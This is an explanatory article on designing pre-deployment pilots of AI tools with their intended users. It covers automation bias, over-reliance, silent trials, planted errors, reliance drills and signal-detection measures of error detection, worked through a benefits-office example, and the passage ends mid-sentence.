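# Pilot tests of AI tools with their intended users: measuring reliance and error detection before deployment

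## What is a pilot with intended users, and what does it add to testing the model alone?

A pilot of an AI tool is a small, time-limited trial with the people who will use it, run before the organisation deploys the tool generally. The participants receive the tool's outputs, some of them wrong, and decide what to do with each. In a simulation pilot they work on prepared or past cases, so no real decision depends on the result. In a limited live pilot they work on real cases, with few users, extra checks and a set end date. In both kinds, the organisation learns how often its staff notice a mistake and how often they change an output that was right, which it cannot learn by testing the model alone.

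Suppose a benefits office wants to introduce an AI tool that summarises case files for its caseworkers. It first asks 20 caseworkers to review 20 summaries each, including 4 in which it has planted an error to see who notices.

### Oversight, reliance and automation bias

The office is counting on its caseworkers to catch the tool's errors. This is called human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system's outputs and intervene when these are wrong or harmful. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that a human and a machine together will make better decisions. Operators may accept an output because they feel unqualified to challenge it, or because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to have been right.

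*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when a caseworker reads a file that the tool could not process. Error detection requires the caseworker to spot mistakes such as a wrong income figure in a summary that looks finished. In synergy, the caseworker corrects the wrong summaries and leaves the right ones unchanged, so that person and tool together do better than either would alone. Joint performance is the quality of the final decisions that person and tool produce together. It can fall as well as rise because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, overseers sometimes miss errors and sometimes add their own.

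Reliance is what a user does with an output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude towards the tool. A user over-relies by accepting an output that is wrong and under-relies by rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology, which included the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. As an example of over-reliance by professionals, Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Trust is one reason people rely on a tool, but wanting to save time or reduce workload can be enough.

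Counting how often users agree with the tool does not reveal over-reliance. If a tool produces 100 outputs, 90 of them correct, two users can each accept 90 and end up with different results. The first accepts the 90 correct outputs and fixes the 10 wrong ones, so all 100 results are correct. The second accepts the 10 wrong outputs and 80 correct ones, then changes the other 10 correct ones to wrong answers, so only 80 results are correct. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies from their review if they recorded only measures such as accuracy, agreement or changes of decision, because these do not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

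Generated text adds a further complication because an output can be partly right. A summary may give the claimant's address, household and rent correctly but get the income wrong. A caseworker who accepts the whole summary has over-relied on the line about income.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence supports. The idea developed in aviation research in the 1990s. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline-style "glass cockpits", in which screens and computers take over part of the navigation and fault-finding. They described people using the automation's cues as a shortcut instead of checking carefully, and they divided the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the summary leaves out a second job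 and the caseworker never looks for one in the file. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong output without checking it, or even despite contrary evidence, as when the summary states the wrong number of children and the caseworker enters it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured both forms with 80 students on a simulated flight task. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map, and they had to press a button in response to 100 events over eight short flights. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid did not announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

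Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average, they estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time for both events and instructions, so a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.

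Mosier and colleagues put pilots through comparable scenarios in a cockpit study. Imposing accountability on the pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though this finding came only from a post hoc analysis.

### Why the model's accuracy does not settle the result

When a tool is right in 90% of cases, the decisions made with it can be right more or less often than that, depending on who uses it and how.

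| What users do with the outputs | Right results per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 90 |
| Fix half of the errors and spoil nothing | 95 |
| Fix half of the errors and spoil 10% of the right outputs | 86 |

In the last row, the users correct 5 of the 10 wrong outputs but introduce errors into 9 of the 90 right ones, so the office would have had fewer wrong outputs if it had accepted them all unread. Testing the model alone gives 90% accuracy in all three cases.

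The arithmetic generalises. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *d* the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that users reject or correct) and *f* the false rejection rate (the share of right outputs that users reject or wrongly change). If every detected error ends in a correct result, then

joint performance = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

and users improve on the tool only when (1 − *a*)*d* is larger than *af*. With a tool that is right 90% of the time and users who catch half of its errors, the false rejection rate must stay below about 5.6%. With a tool that is right 98% of the time it must stay below about 1%. A better model therefore leaves its users less room for mistaken corrections, and a high accuracy score is no reason to skip the pilot.

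Skitka's averages show the same two effects. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. Students with the aid averaged 88.67. They got between five and six events right when the aid failed, and about five wrong when it was right. Students without the aid averaged 83.68, so the aid did help, but the students added almost nothing to the aid's own score. They were undergraduates with a joystick in one hand, so we shouldn't expect the same proportions from caseworkers.

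A percentage of correct results also counts every mistake equally, but a benefits office would not. An undetected error can stop a family's payment, while a caseworker who needlessly rewrites a good summary wastes a few minutes. The office might reasonably prefer the users who reach 86% if they catch serious errors and introduce only harmless ones. It can only make that choice if it knows both how often users catch errors and how often they introduce them.

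### The usual order of tests

The practice of testing a product with its users comes from human factors research, which studies how people and equipment affect each other's performance. Such evaluations are common in aviation, the military and energy, and usability testing is part of the regulatory process for new medical devices, according to *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022). Usability means how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals with a product in a particular setting.

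The same guideline, known as DECIDE-AI, made user testing a stage of clinical evaluation. It covers the first small-scale use of an AI decision aid in real care. Vasey and colleagues compare the emphasis on safety at this stage with that of early drug trials, which come before large trials of whether a drug works. A consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries produced 27 items that such a study should report, 17 of them specific to AI. The experts agreed that the clinicians who use the tool are also participants in the study, since their experience can change the result. DECIDE-AI sets out what to report but doesn't prescribe how to run the study, so a team can complete the checklist and still have a weak design.

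In 2022 Vasey and colleagues found no agreed names for the stages of testing, and schemes still differ. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, work with three stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a medical review from 2026, lists six, including a randomised trial and surveillance after deployment. For a tool that supports people's decisions, the sequence usually comes down to something like this:

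| Stage | Cases | Who sees the outputs | What the organisation can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | Stored data | Developers and testers | How often the outputs match known answers |
| Silent trial | Live data | Evaluators, but not the people who decide | Whether accuracy holds on current data, and whether the data arrive complete and in the right form |
| Simulation pilot | Prepared or past cases | Intended users | Which wrong outputs users accept and which right ones they reject |
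| Limited live pilot | Real cases, few users | Intended users | The same behaviour under real workload and real consequences |
| General deployment | All cases | All users | Rare failures and changes over time |

The first stage, testing the model on stored data, takes the fewest resources, but its results are the easiest to misread because the stored data may differ from the data the tool will be used on. Kwong and colleagues built a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On stored images it scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 means the model ranks every kidney with such an obstruction above every kidney without one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

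The team then ran the model in a silent trial on new patients from August to December 2020, while clinicians treated them as usual and did not see the predictions. The score fell to 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed. The new patients were younger on average, but most of the drop came from the image files, because the stored images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the score rose to about 0.85. A retrained version reached 0.91 on a second set of new patients.

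This is a good reason to run the silent trial before the pilots. If the hospital had started with a pilot, it would have measured how clinicians respond to a model that gives the same answer for every child. The benefits office could run a similar trial by having the tool summarise each new file for some weeks and storing the summaries where caseworkers can't see them. Caseworkers would work from the files, and a reviewer would later compare the summaries with the files.

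The silent trial is also called a "shadow trial" or "silent evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). By design, it cannot show how anyone reacts to a wrong output. Kwong's team used the period to ask families for their views and to time the software, which took less than a minute per prediction, but neither tests whether a clinician would catch a mistake. Other teams study the human side even less. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. These overwhelmingly reported technical measures of the model, with relatively little discussion of how people interact with it. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care existed,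 though a research collaboration called Project CANAIRI is developing guidance.

Evaluators can collect a different kind of evidence once users see the outputs. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes the same distinction between silent deployment, which yields a comparison of outputs with outcomes, and human review, which yields edits, overrides, acceptances and rejections. Before general deployment, only the two kinds of pilot can supply this evidence of how users respond.

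In a simulation pilot, the organisation knows the right answer to every case, so it can tell when users were wrong to accept the tool's output. It can also choose the cases. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare file in which income records conflict with the claimant's declared income. A simulation can include several such files, even if none would appear in an ordinary week. It can also reveal problems with the screen itself. In *Using human factors methods to mitigate bias*, Militello, Diiulio and Wilson (2025) draw on their work on a clinical decision aid to argue that bias does not come from the algorithm alone, and that a team can find users' errors of interpretation before it releases the application.

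Some of the experts behind DECIDE-AI wanted to confine this human factors work to the period before live use. The group decided against it, reasoning that even a thorough evaluation beforehand will not reliably reveal every problem that arises in live use. Vasey and colleagues call a setting "live" when the decisions made there directly affect patients' care. In the benefits office, a limited live pilot would mean that a few caseworkers use the summaries to decide real claims for a set number of weeks, while a colleague checks their decisions against the full files. Without that second check, the office would often not know which summaries had been wrong. It might learn of a missing income record only if the claimant appealed, and some claimants never appeal.

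## How is such a pilot designed, step by step?

The benefits office begins with a simulation pilot. It writes down the claim it wants to test, recruits caseworkers, builds a set of cases, and chooses the errors to plant and a comparison. Then it runs the sessions, debriefs the participants and reports the result.

### The claim and the participants

The office writes a claim specific enough to test: a caseworker who has the summary and the full file on screen, and eight minutes for the case, will correct a wrong summary and leave a right one unchanged. "Caseworkers will check the summaries" would be too vague, since no result could contradict it. The office also sets a minimum detection rate and a maximum false rejection rate before the first session, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. According to ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, a written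 test plan should cover the criteria, the sampling method and size, the target accuracy rates and the acceptable tolerance.

The participants should match the people who will use the tool later. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS recommends usability tests with representative operators and a record of any unexpected reactions. A call for volunteers tends to attract people who already like new software, so the office draws names at random from the staff list. It excludes anyone who helped build the tool or the case set.

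Participants need to have the same mix of experience as the intended users, because experience can affect how people respond to the AI's errors. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists), 10 at an early stage and 10 at an advanced one. They checked the residents' accounts of their training against the hospital's records. The two groups responded so differently to wrong AI estimates that an average over all 20 residents would have described neither group. In the benefits office, a quarter of the caseworkers have less than a year's experience, so 5 of the 20 participants do too (leaving aside for now whether 20 people are enough).

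The workload in the pilot should also match the workload after deployment. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), suggests going through the process several times with the staff concerned to estimate how long a decision takes. The office does this with a few spare files and arrives at eight minutes, which it allows in the pilot and plans to allow after deployment. If it gave participants unlimited time in a quiet room, it would be testing them under conditions they won't have later.

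### Cases with known right answers

Two experienced caseworkers who are not taking part in the pilot separately read 20 closed files and list the facts that determine each payment, such as income, rent and who lives in the household. They compare their lists and replace any file they can't agree on.

Most of these facts can be checked against a document, so verifying them is easier than in medicine. Atman and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 Turbo write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. Two radiologists reviewed every case, edited it where necessary and agreed on the diagnosis and the right next step. Because the patients did not exist, no biopsy could confirm the radiologists' answers, so the study measured whether residents agreed with two experts.

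In parts of intensive care, doctors have no accepted standard for the right treatment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* therefore measured whether clinicians in a realistic physical simulation could spot unsafe AI recommendations. An organisation whose decisions depend heavily on judgement could similarly plant only outputs that all its experts would reject.

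The people who decide the correct answers should do so before seeing the tool's output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They showed 12 experts its scores, some of which they had altered. A researcher had set the correct scores after reading the experts' own ratings and the AI's commentary, and reading the commentary may have biased the answer key towards the AI. The team recognised this problem and also compared the AI's scores with a consensus of the ratings the experts gave before seeing any AI output.

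The outputs treated as correct also need checking. If the tool has made a real mistake in one of them, a caseworker who fixes it will be recorded as having spoiled a correct summary. Dong and colleagues left 86 scores unaltered, but 6 of these were more than a point away from the right answer. They excluded those 6 when they analysed how well experts distinguished planted errors from correct scores. The benefits office checks its 20 correct summaries against the files line by line and fixes any mistakes before the pilot.

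Past files also contain personal data. In *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) describe a sandbox (a test environment separate from live records) for AI tools that handle patients' messages. Their masking software found 95.1% of the identifying details in a hand-checked sample. Because it missed some, they still treated every message as if it could identify a patient. For the same reason, the benefits office restricts who can open its files even after removing names and addresses.

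### Choosing the errors to plant

The best source of planted errors is a record of the tool's own past errors. The benefits office has one from its silent trial. Without a silent trial, users can collect one themselves. In the two-month pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI tool that drafts notes from conversations with patients. They assessed 356 of its 7,545 notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (content the AI made up) and bias. They also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, defines seven error categories in advance, including contradictions between parts of a document.

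Errors that a team invents may not resemble the ones its users will encounter. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, but Litvak notes that nobody knows how his mix of errors compares with the errors in real papers. The 71% therefore can't be taken as the detection rate for ordinary manuscripts, just as a caseworker's detection rate on unrealistic errors couldn't be taken as their rate on ordinary files.

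The type of error affects how hard it is to find. The seven of Litvak's errors that every system missed were all omissions. His reviewers were machines, but *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, uses simulation studies to explain why people may struggle too: they have to recognise that something is absent, whereas with other errors they only correct what is there. If the benefits office planted only wrong figures, it could record a high detection rate and still not know whether anyone would notice a missing second job.

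Invented facts are easiest to add to the test where the source lacks information. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares how earlier user studies introduced AI errors. In one study, an AI-generated persona (an imaginary customer used in product research) answered a question its data didn't cover, and the researchers recorded whether people adopted the answer. The office can do the same with a file that doesn't mention a partner's job.

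An error's severity and how hard it is to detect vary separately. Two swapped digits in the rent are hard to see and can change the payment, while a misspelt street name is easy to see and usually changes nothing. Joint Activity Testing, a method of evaluating people and AI together, also uses cases that range from easy to hard. The overall detection rate will be high if the team plants only obvious errors and low if it plants only obscure ones, so the report has to give the results by type and severity.

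Omissions made up half of the errors in the office's silent trial, so it gives them half of the places:

| Type | What the summary contains | What the file contains | Wrong versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | One employer | Payslips from two employers | 10 |
| Invention | "Partner works part-time" | Nothing about the partner's work | 5 |
| Wrong figure | Rent of 640 a month | Tenancy agreement with rent of 460 a month | 5 |

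About half of the errors in each row would change a payment.

A model can write the wrong versions. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) used a prompt that rewrote a chatbot's answer to be materially wrong while keeping it fluent and in the same style, and tested beforehand whether the errors were plausible. Using a model saves effort when a study needs hundreds of errors. The office needs 20, so a caseworker writes them by hand, changing one fact in each summary. The caseworker keeps the length and layout the same because participants might otherwise recognise a planted error by its appearance.

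Before an error goes into the pilot, the office must confirm that its staff could catch it without the tool. Under the definition in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024), a person over-relies only when they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. Someone who would have missed the second job anyway lacks the skill or time to catch it, and a warning about trusting AI will not help them.

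*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit, reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes for the same six patients without AI, and 21 of these 36 notes left out the item missing from that patient's draft. If a physician had approved one of the six drafts unchanged, the researchers could not have confidently attributed the omission to the draft. They suggest that the missing items were not very important.

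Dong and colleagues screened their planted errors by asking whether an expert could verify each one from the video. They rejected errors that required outside knowledge or on which the experts had no clear consensus. Of 34 altered scores, 26 passed. The other 8 could not serve as examples of correct output either, because the team had altered them, so almost a quarter of the planted errors produced no usable data. The benefits office screens its errors earlier, by having four colleagues outside the pilot process the 20 files without summaries. It replaces an error if most of them get that fact wrong.

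The pilot's designers also choose what share of the tool's outputs will contain errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set the error rate of an AI diagram tool at 10%, 30% or 50% in an experiment with 577 people. Participants who saw more errors used the tool less. The office plants errors in 20% of its summaries so that a short pilot includes enough of them. If the tool is wrong in 5% of summaries in ordinary use, caseworkers will see four times as many errors in the pilot, and some will become more suspicious than they would be in their normal work.

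### Choosing the comparison

To learn how the tool affected people's judgement, the organisation has to compare the same kind of decision under different conditions, because a detection rate alone does not show this.

| Design | What it isolates | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups with and without AI | The effect of the tool as a whole | Differences between the people in small groups |
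| Crossover: everyone works with and without AI, in two rounds | The tool's effect on the same people | Learning, fatigue and memory between rounds |
| Right and wrong AI versions of the same case | The effect of a wrong output compared with a right one | An unusually high share of wrong outputs |
| User first: judge alone, then see the AI output and revise | How the output changes a judgement already made | A second look at the case, and attachment to the first answer |
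| AI first: see the output, then decide | Behaviour in the order that most tools impose | No record of what the user would have decided alone |

Crossover designs suit small pilots because each participant is compared with themselves. *Utility of a Smartphone-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Pressure Ulcer Management* split physicians into two groups. One group answered questions 1–5 with the tool, waited at least a week and answered questions 6–10 without it. The other group answered questions 1–5 without the tool and questions 6–10 with it. New questions kept physicians from repeating remembered answers, and the gap gave them time to forget the tool's advice. But anything the first group had learned from the tool would outlast the gap and make their unaided work look better.

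Assigning the two orders at random also keeps differences in case difficulty from biasing the comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, a trial of a tool that helps to assign diagnosis codes, the ten notes in the first round averaged 307 tokens (words or parts of words) and the ten in the second averaged 166. Half of the participants used the tool on the longer set and half on the shorter set. Had everyone used it in the second round, the effect of the shorter notes would have been attributed to the tool.

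Atman and colleagues made two forms of their questionnaire, and a case that had a correct risk estimate on one form had an incorrect one on the other. Each resident received one form at random, so nobody saw a case twice, and any average difference between the two versions of a case comes from the estimate, not the case. But no resident worked without an estimate. Even with a correct one, early-stage residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the correct category, and Atman and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in skill may explain part of the difficulty. A round without AI would have shown how large that part was.

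Dong and colleagues chose the user-first order. Their experts scored all the videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Since no group took a second look without the AI, some of that gain may have come from reconsidering the video. The user-first order also gives people their own answer to compare with the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends an independent first assessment for this purpose, as a way to train clinicians against automation bias. If assessing first does reduce that bias, a user-first pilot will understate over-reliance in a workplace where people see the AI's output before making their own assessment.

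An organisation should therefore use the order it intends to use in daily work. Caseworkers who had to read the whole file before opening the summary would save no time, so the benefits office shows the summary first. It combines this with right and wrong versions of each file, spread over five forms:

| | Files 1–4 | Files 5–8 | Files 9–12 | Files 13–16 | Files 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
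| Form B | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Form C | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Form D | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Form E | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The files appear in random order. Each block of four contains two omissions, one invention and one wrong figure. Four caseworkers receive each form, including one with less than a year's experience. So 4 caseworkers see each file with an error in its summary, and 16 see it with a correct summary. In total, the 20 caseworkers complete 400 reviews, 80 of summaries with a planted error and 320 of correct ones.

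This design lets the office compare what caseworkers do with the same file when its summary is right and when it is wrong. It doesn't show whether caseworkers make better decisions with the tool than with the file alone, though the work of the four colleagues who screened the errors gives a hint. To find out, the office would have to add a second set of files and run a crossover.

### Consent and protection from harm

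The caseworkers should agree to take part, which requires knowing roughly what the test involves. But if they know where the errors are, the test can't measure whether they would find them. Dong and colleagues told their experts that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but did not disclose that they had altered scores. The benefits office is more open, because its participants are employees who will have to trust the office afterwards. It tells them that some summaries contain deliberate errors, that it will explain these at the end, and that anyone may withdraw without giving a reason. It does not tell them how many errors there are or where.

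Being open with the office's caseworkers about the pilot will probably make them check more carefully than usual, so their detection rate is likely to be higher than in normal work. *Check the box!* describes an older flight-simulation study in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than the control group. The office can limit this effect by using the same instructions and on-screen warnings that it will use after deployment. The wording is also worth testing separately because, as Militello and colleagues warn, the way a tool communicates risk can influence bias in unexpected ways.

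A planted error must never reach a claimant. The EDPS accepts regularly injecting simulated anomalies only when the organisation can do so without affecting individuals or impairing the operators' work. In the simulation pilot, the office runs the summaries on a system with no connection to payments or live records, and deletes the versions with planted errors afterwards. In a limited live pilot, it would plant errors only if the software could block the decision and alert the caseworker at once. Even then, a caseworker who has read a false income figure might repeat it to the claimant on the phone.

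Testing can also harm the staff. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring may make people less willing to challenge an algorithm, and cites employment offices in Poland, where staff received a handbook stating that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct the algorithm's profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. An organisation that counts corrections in this way may discourage staff from making the corrections it hopes to measure.

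For this reason the office gives each caseworker a code and does not show managers individual results. Those results would also be a poor basis for judging anyone, because a caseworker who catches 90% of errors in the long run still has a 34% chance of missing at least one of four (1 − 0.9⁴).

### Reliance drills in ordinary work

Scheduled sessions have an obvious weakness: people know that they are in a test. Hunter and colleagues propose the reliance drill, an exercise in which an organisation deliberately makes a working AI system perform worse to see whether its users still follow it. They compare it to phishing simulations, in which companies send fake scam emails to their own employees. Their example is an AI assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails, and the procedure has five steps:

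1. **Set criteria for impairing the AI.** The organisation decides which errors make the AI worse than its staff. Doctors can be expected to give reliable medical information, so any mistake that could harm a patient's health qualifies, however fast the draft arrives.
2. **Assess the risk.** Most patient emails are not urgent. Doctors can suspend the drill when one is, and the email system can refuse to send anything during a drill.
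3. **Run the drill.** In one of every thousand drafts, the AI follows a hidden instruction to include a small medical inaccuracy. A doctor who tries to send that draft gets a warning immediately.
4. **Look for collateral harm.** Investigators check that no error got through. They also watch for anxiety among staff, for excessive distrust of the AI and for people who switch to outside AI tools to avoid the drills.
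5. **Correct over-reliance.** The organisation starts with a warning and moves to a course if the problem continues. When many people fail, it changes the procedure or, in the extreme, removes the AI.

The difficult decision in the risk assessment is how to balance realism against safety. An unannounced drill during normal work gives a better picture of what people do, but it also gives false information to someone making a real decision. Hunter and colleagues base the choice on how confident the investigator is of stopping the drill before it does serious harm. They would have less confidence where people work under time pressure or cannot reverse a decision. For nuclear command and control, they rule out live drills and allow drills only in a training environment.

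All of this is a proposal, and Hunter and colleagues report no trial of reliance drills in medicine or any other field. They do outline one, which would split about 150 or more medical students into three groups: one without AI, one with AI, and one with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. Until someone runs such an experiment, nobody can say whether drills reduce over-reliance or merely teach people to distrust the tool.

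Drills also produce data too slowly for a pilot. At one error per thousand outputs, the benefits office would need about 80,000 summaries to obtain the 80 planted errors that it gets from 400 summaries. Drills make more sense after deployment, as a recurring check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a similar check called mystery shopping, in which an organisation occasionally introduces misleading data or outputs and sees whether staff detect them. It adds that staff could regularly be given a decision to make without the algorithm. Both suggestions come from the consultation draft, and the authority announced its completed guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

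### Debriefing and reporting

The office debriefs its caseworkers only after the last session, because an earlier debrief could reveal to a colleague with a different form which files to watch. Each caseworker then sees the four errors planted in their files, each beside the relevant page, and explains what they did with it. Someone who missed the second job may have skipped the payslips, or may have seen them and assumed the tool had already counted them. The office also asks the questions that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends for tests before deployment: how much time the check needed, what knowledge was missing, and which relevant facts the algorithm left out.

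Participants have just used a tool that was wrong in one summary out of five, and some will conclude that it is always that bad. The debriefing also has to correct this impression, so the office tells them that it planted those errors and gives them the error rate from the silent trial. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing partly because people who have failed a test may start to reject good advice.

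They would also have the organisation warn those who fail, whereas the EDPS wants failures to lead to a review of root causes, not scapegoating. The EDPS's approach suits a pilot better. If 12 of the 20 caseworkers each miss at least one omission, the most likely cause is the screen, the instructions or the time allowed, all of which the office can still change.

The report goes to senior management, as the ICO expects, and to staff representatives. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that the results and any resulting changes can go into the data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks to people whose data an organisation uses. Dong and colleagues published their complete list of planted errors and screening decisions. The office should attach its own list to the report so that readers can judge whether the errors were too easy to detect. The report should also state what did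 not go to plan. For example, if two caseworkers withdraw, the detection rate is based on 72 planted errors instead of 80, and fewer than four caseworkers will have read the wrong version of some files.

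## How are reliance and error detection measured?

After the sessions, the benefits office has 400 reviews to count. Suppose its caseworkers rejected 48 of the 80 wrong summaries and 16 of the 320 right ones. Each review belongs in one of four cells:

| | Caseworker accepts | Caseworker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary wrong | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Summary right | 304 | 16 | 320 |
| Total | 336 | 64 | 400 |

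### Rates from the four cells

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Wrong summaries rejected ÷ all wrong summaries | 48/80 = 60% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong summaries accepted ÷ all wrong summaries | 32/80 = 40% |
| False rejection rate | Right summaries rejected ÷ all right summaries | 16/320 = 5% |
| Override rate | All summaries rejected ÷ all summaries | 64/400 = 16% |

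The detection and over-reliance rates add up to 100%, so reporting one is enough. The false rejection rate measures under-reliance. Each figure has a margin of error, which depends on the number of users and cases.

The override rate alone, like a count of agreements, does not measure how often caseworkers accepted correct summaries or rejected incorrect ones. Caseworkers who rejected 64 correct summaries and accepted every incorrect one would also have an override rate of 16%.

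Counting all correct decisions together has a similar weakness. The caseworkers responded correctly in 352 of 400 reviews, or 88%. They would also have scored 88% if they had caught only 32 errors and rejected no correct summaries. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one kind of data, adding explanations raised the combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who saw only the combined score might have concluded that explanations help people catch errors.

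The office also needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. A caseworker who corrects a street name but leaves the wrong rent has edited the summary without detecting the planted error. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a planted error. Participants commented on each output in writing. The researchers compared the comments with a list of the errors and did not count a complaint about something else as finding the error.

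Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a correct result either. Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection depends partly on whether the available interventions work. A caseworker who spots the wrong rent may replace it with another wrong figure, so the office also records what happens after each rejection.

What happens after a false rejection matters even more when errors are rare. If the tool is wrong in 5% of summaries in ordinary use and the caseworkers behave as they did in the pilot, then out of 1,000 summaries they will reject 30 of the 50 wrong ones and about 48 of the 950 right ones. Most of their rejections will be mistaken, although three-quarters were justified in the pilot. If all 48 false rejections lead to errors in the claims, the office will have 68 errors, compared with 50 if it had accepted every summary. If the caseworkers instead go back to the file and get the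 facts right, the office will have 20 errors and will have lost some time.

### Poor discrimination or reluctance to object

A detection rate of 60% can have two causes. Caseworkers may be unable to tell wrong summaries from right ones, or they may have doubts and not report them. Evaluators can distinguish these causes with signal detection theory, which uses the detection and false rejection rates together.

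Here the signal is an error. The theory assumes that every summary, right or wrong, arouses some suspicion, and that wrong ones arouse more on average. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of summary, and the two curves have the same width. The caseworker objects when suspicion passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. To calculate both, the function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.60) is 0.253 and *z*(0.05) is −1.645:

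*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate) = 0.253 + 1.645 ≈ 1.90

*c* = −½ [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false rejection rate)] = −½ (0.253 − 1.645) ≈ 0.70

A *d′* of 0 would mean that the caseworkers reject wrong summaries no more often than right ones. At 1.90 they can tell them apart fairly well. The positive *c* means that they are slow to reject. Compare them with an imaginary second office that has the same detection rate:

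| | Detection rate | False rejection rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Second office | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Caseworkers in the second office readily object to summaries but can barely tell which ones contain errors. Urging them to be more critical would make them reject more correct summaries as well as more faulty ones. They need something that makes errors easier to recognise, such as a link from each figure to its source page, or more time with the file.

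The caseworkers in the benefits office could catch more errors without any new skill by moving their threshold to the midpoint, which would raise their detection rate to about 83% and their false rejection rate to about 17%. The office could encourage this by making corrections quicker to enter and by assuring staff that nobody will hold an unnecessary correction against them. Staff in the Polish employment offices expected to have to explain every correction, and better training in spotting errors would not have removed that fear.

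Whether the caseworkers are too reluctant depends on what each mistake costs. The threshold that minimises the total cost is

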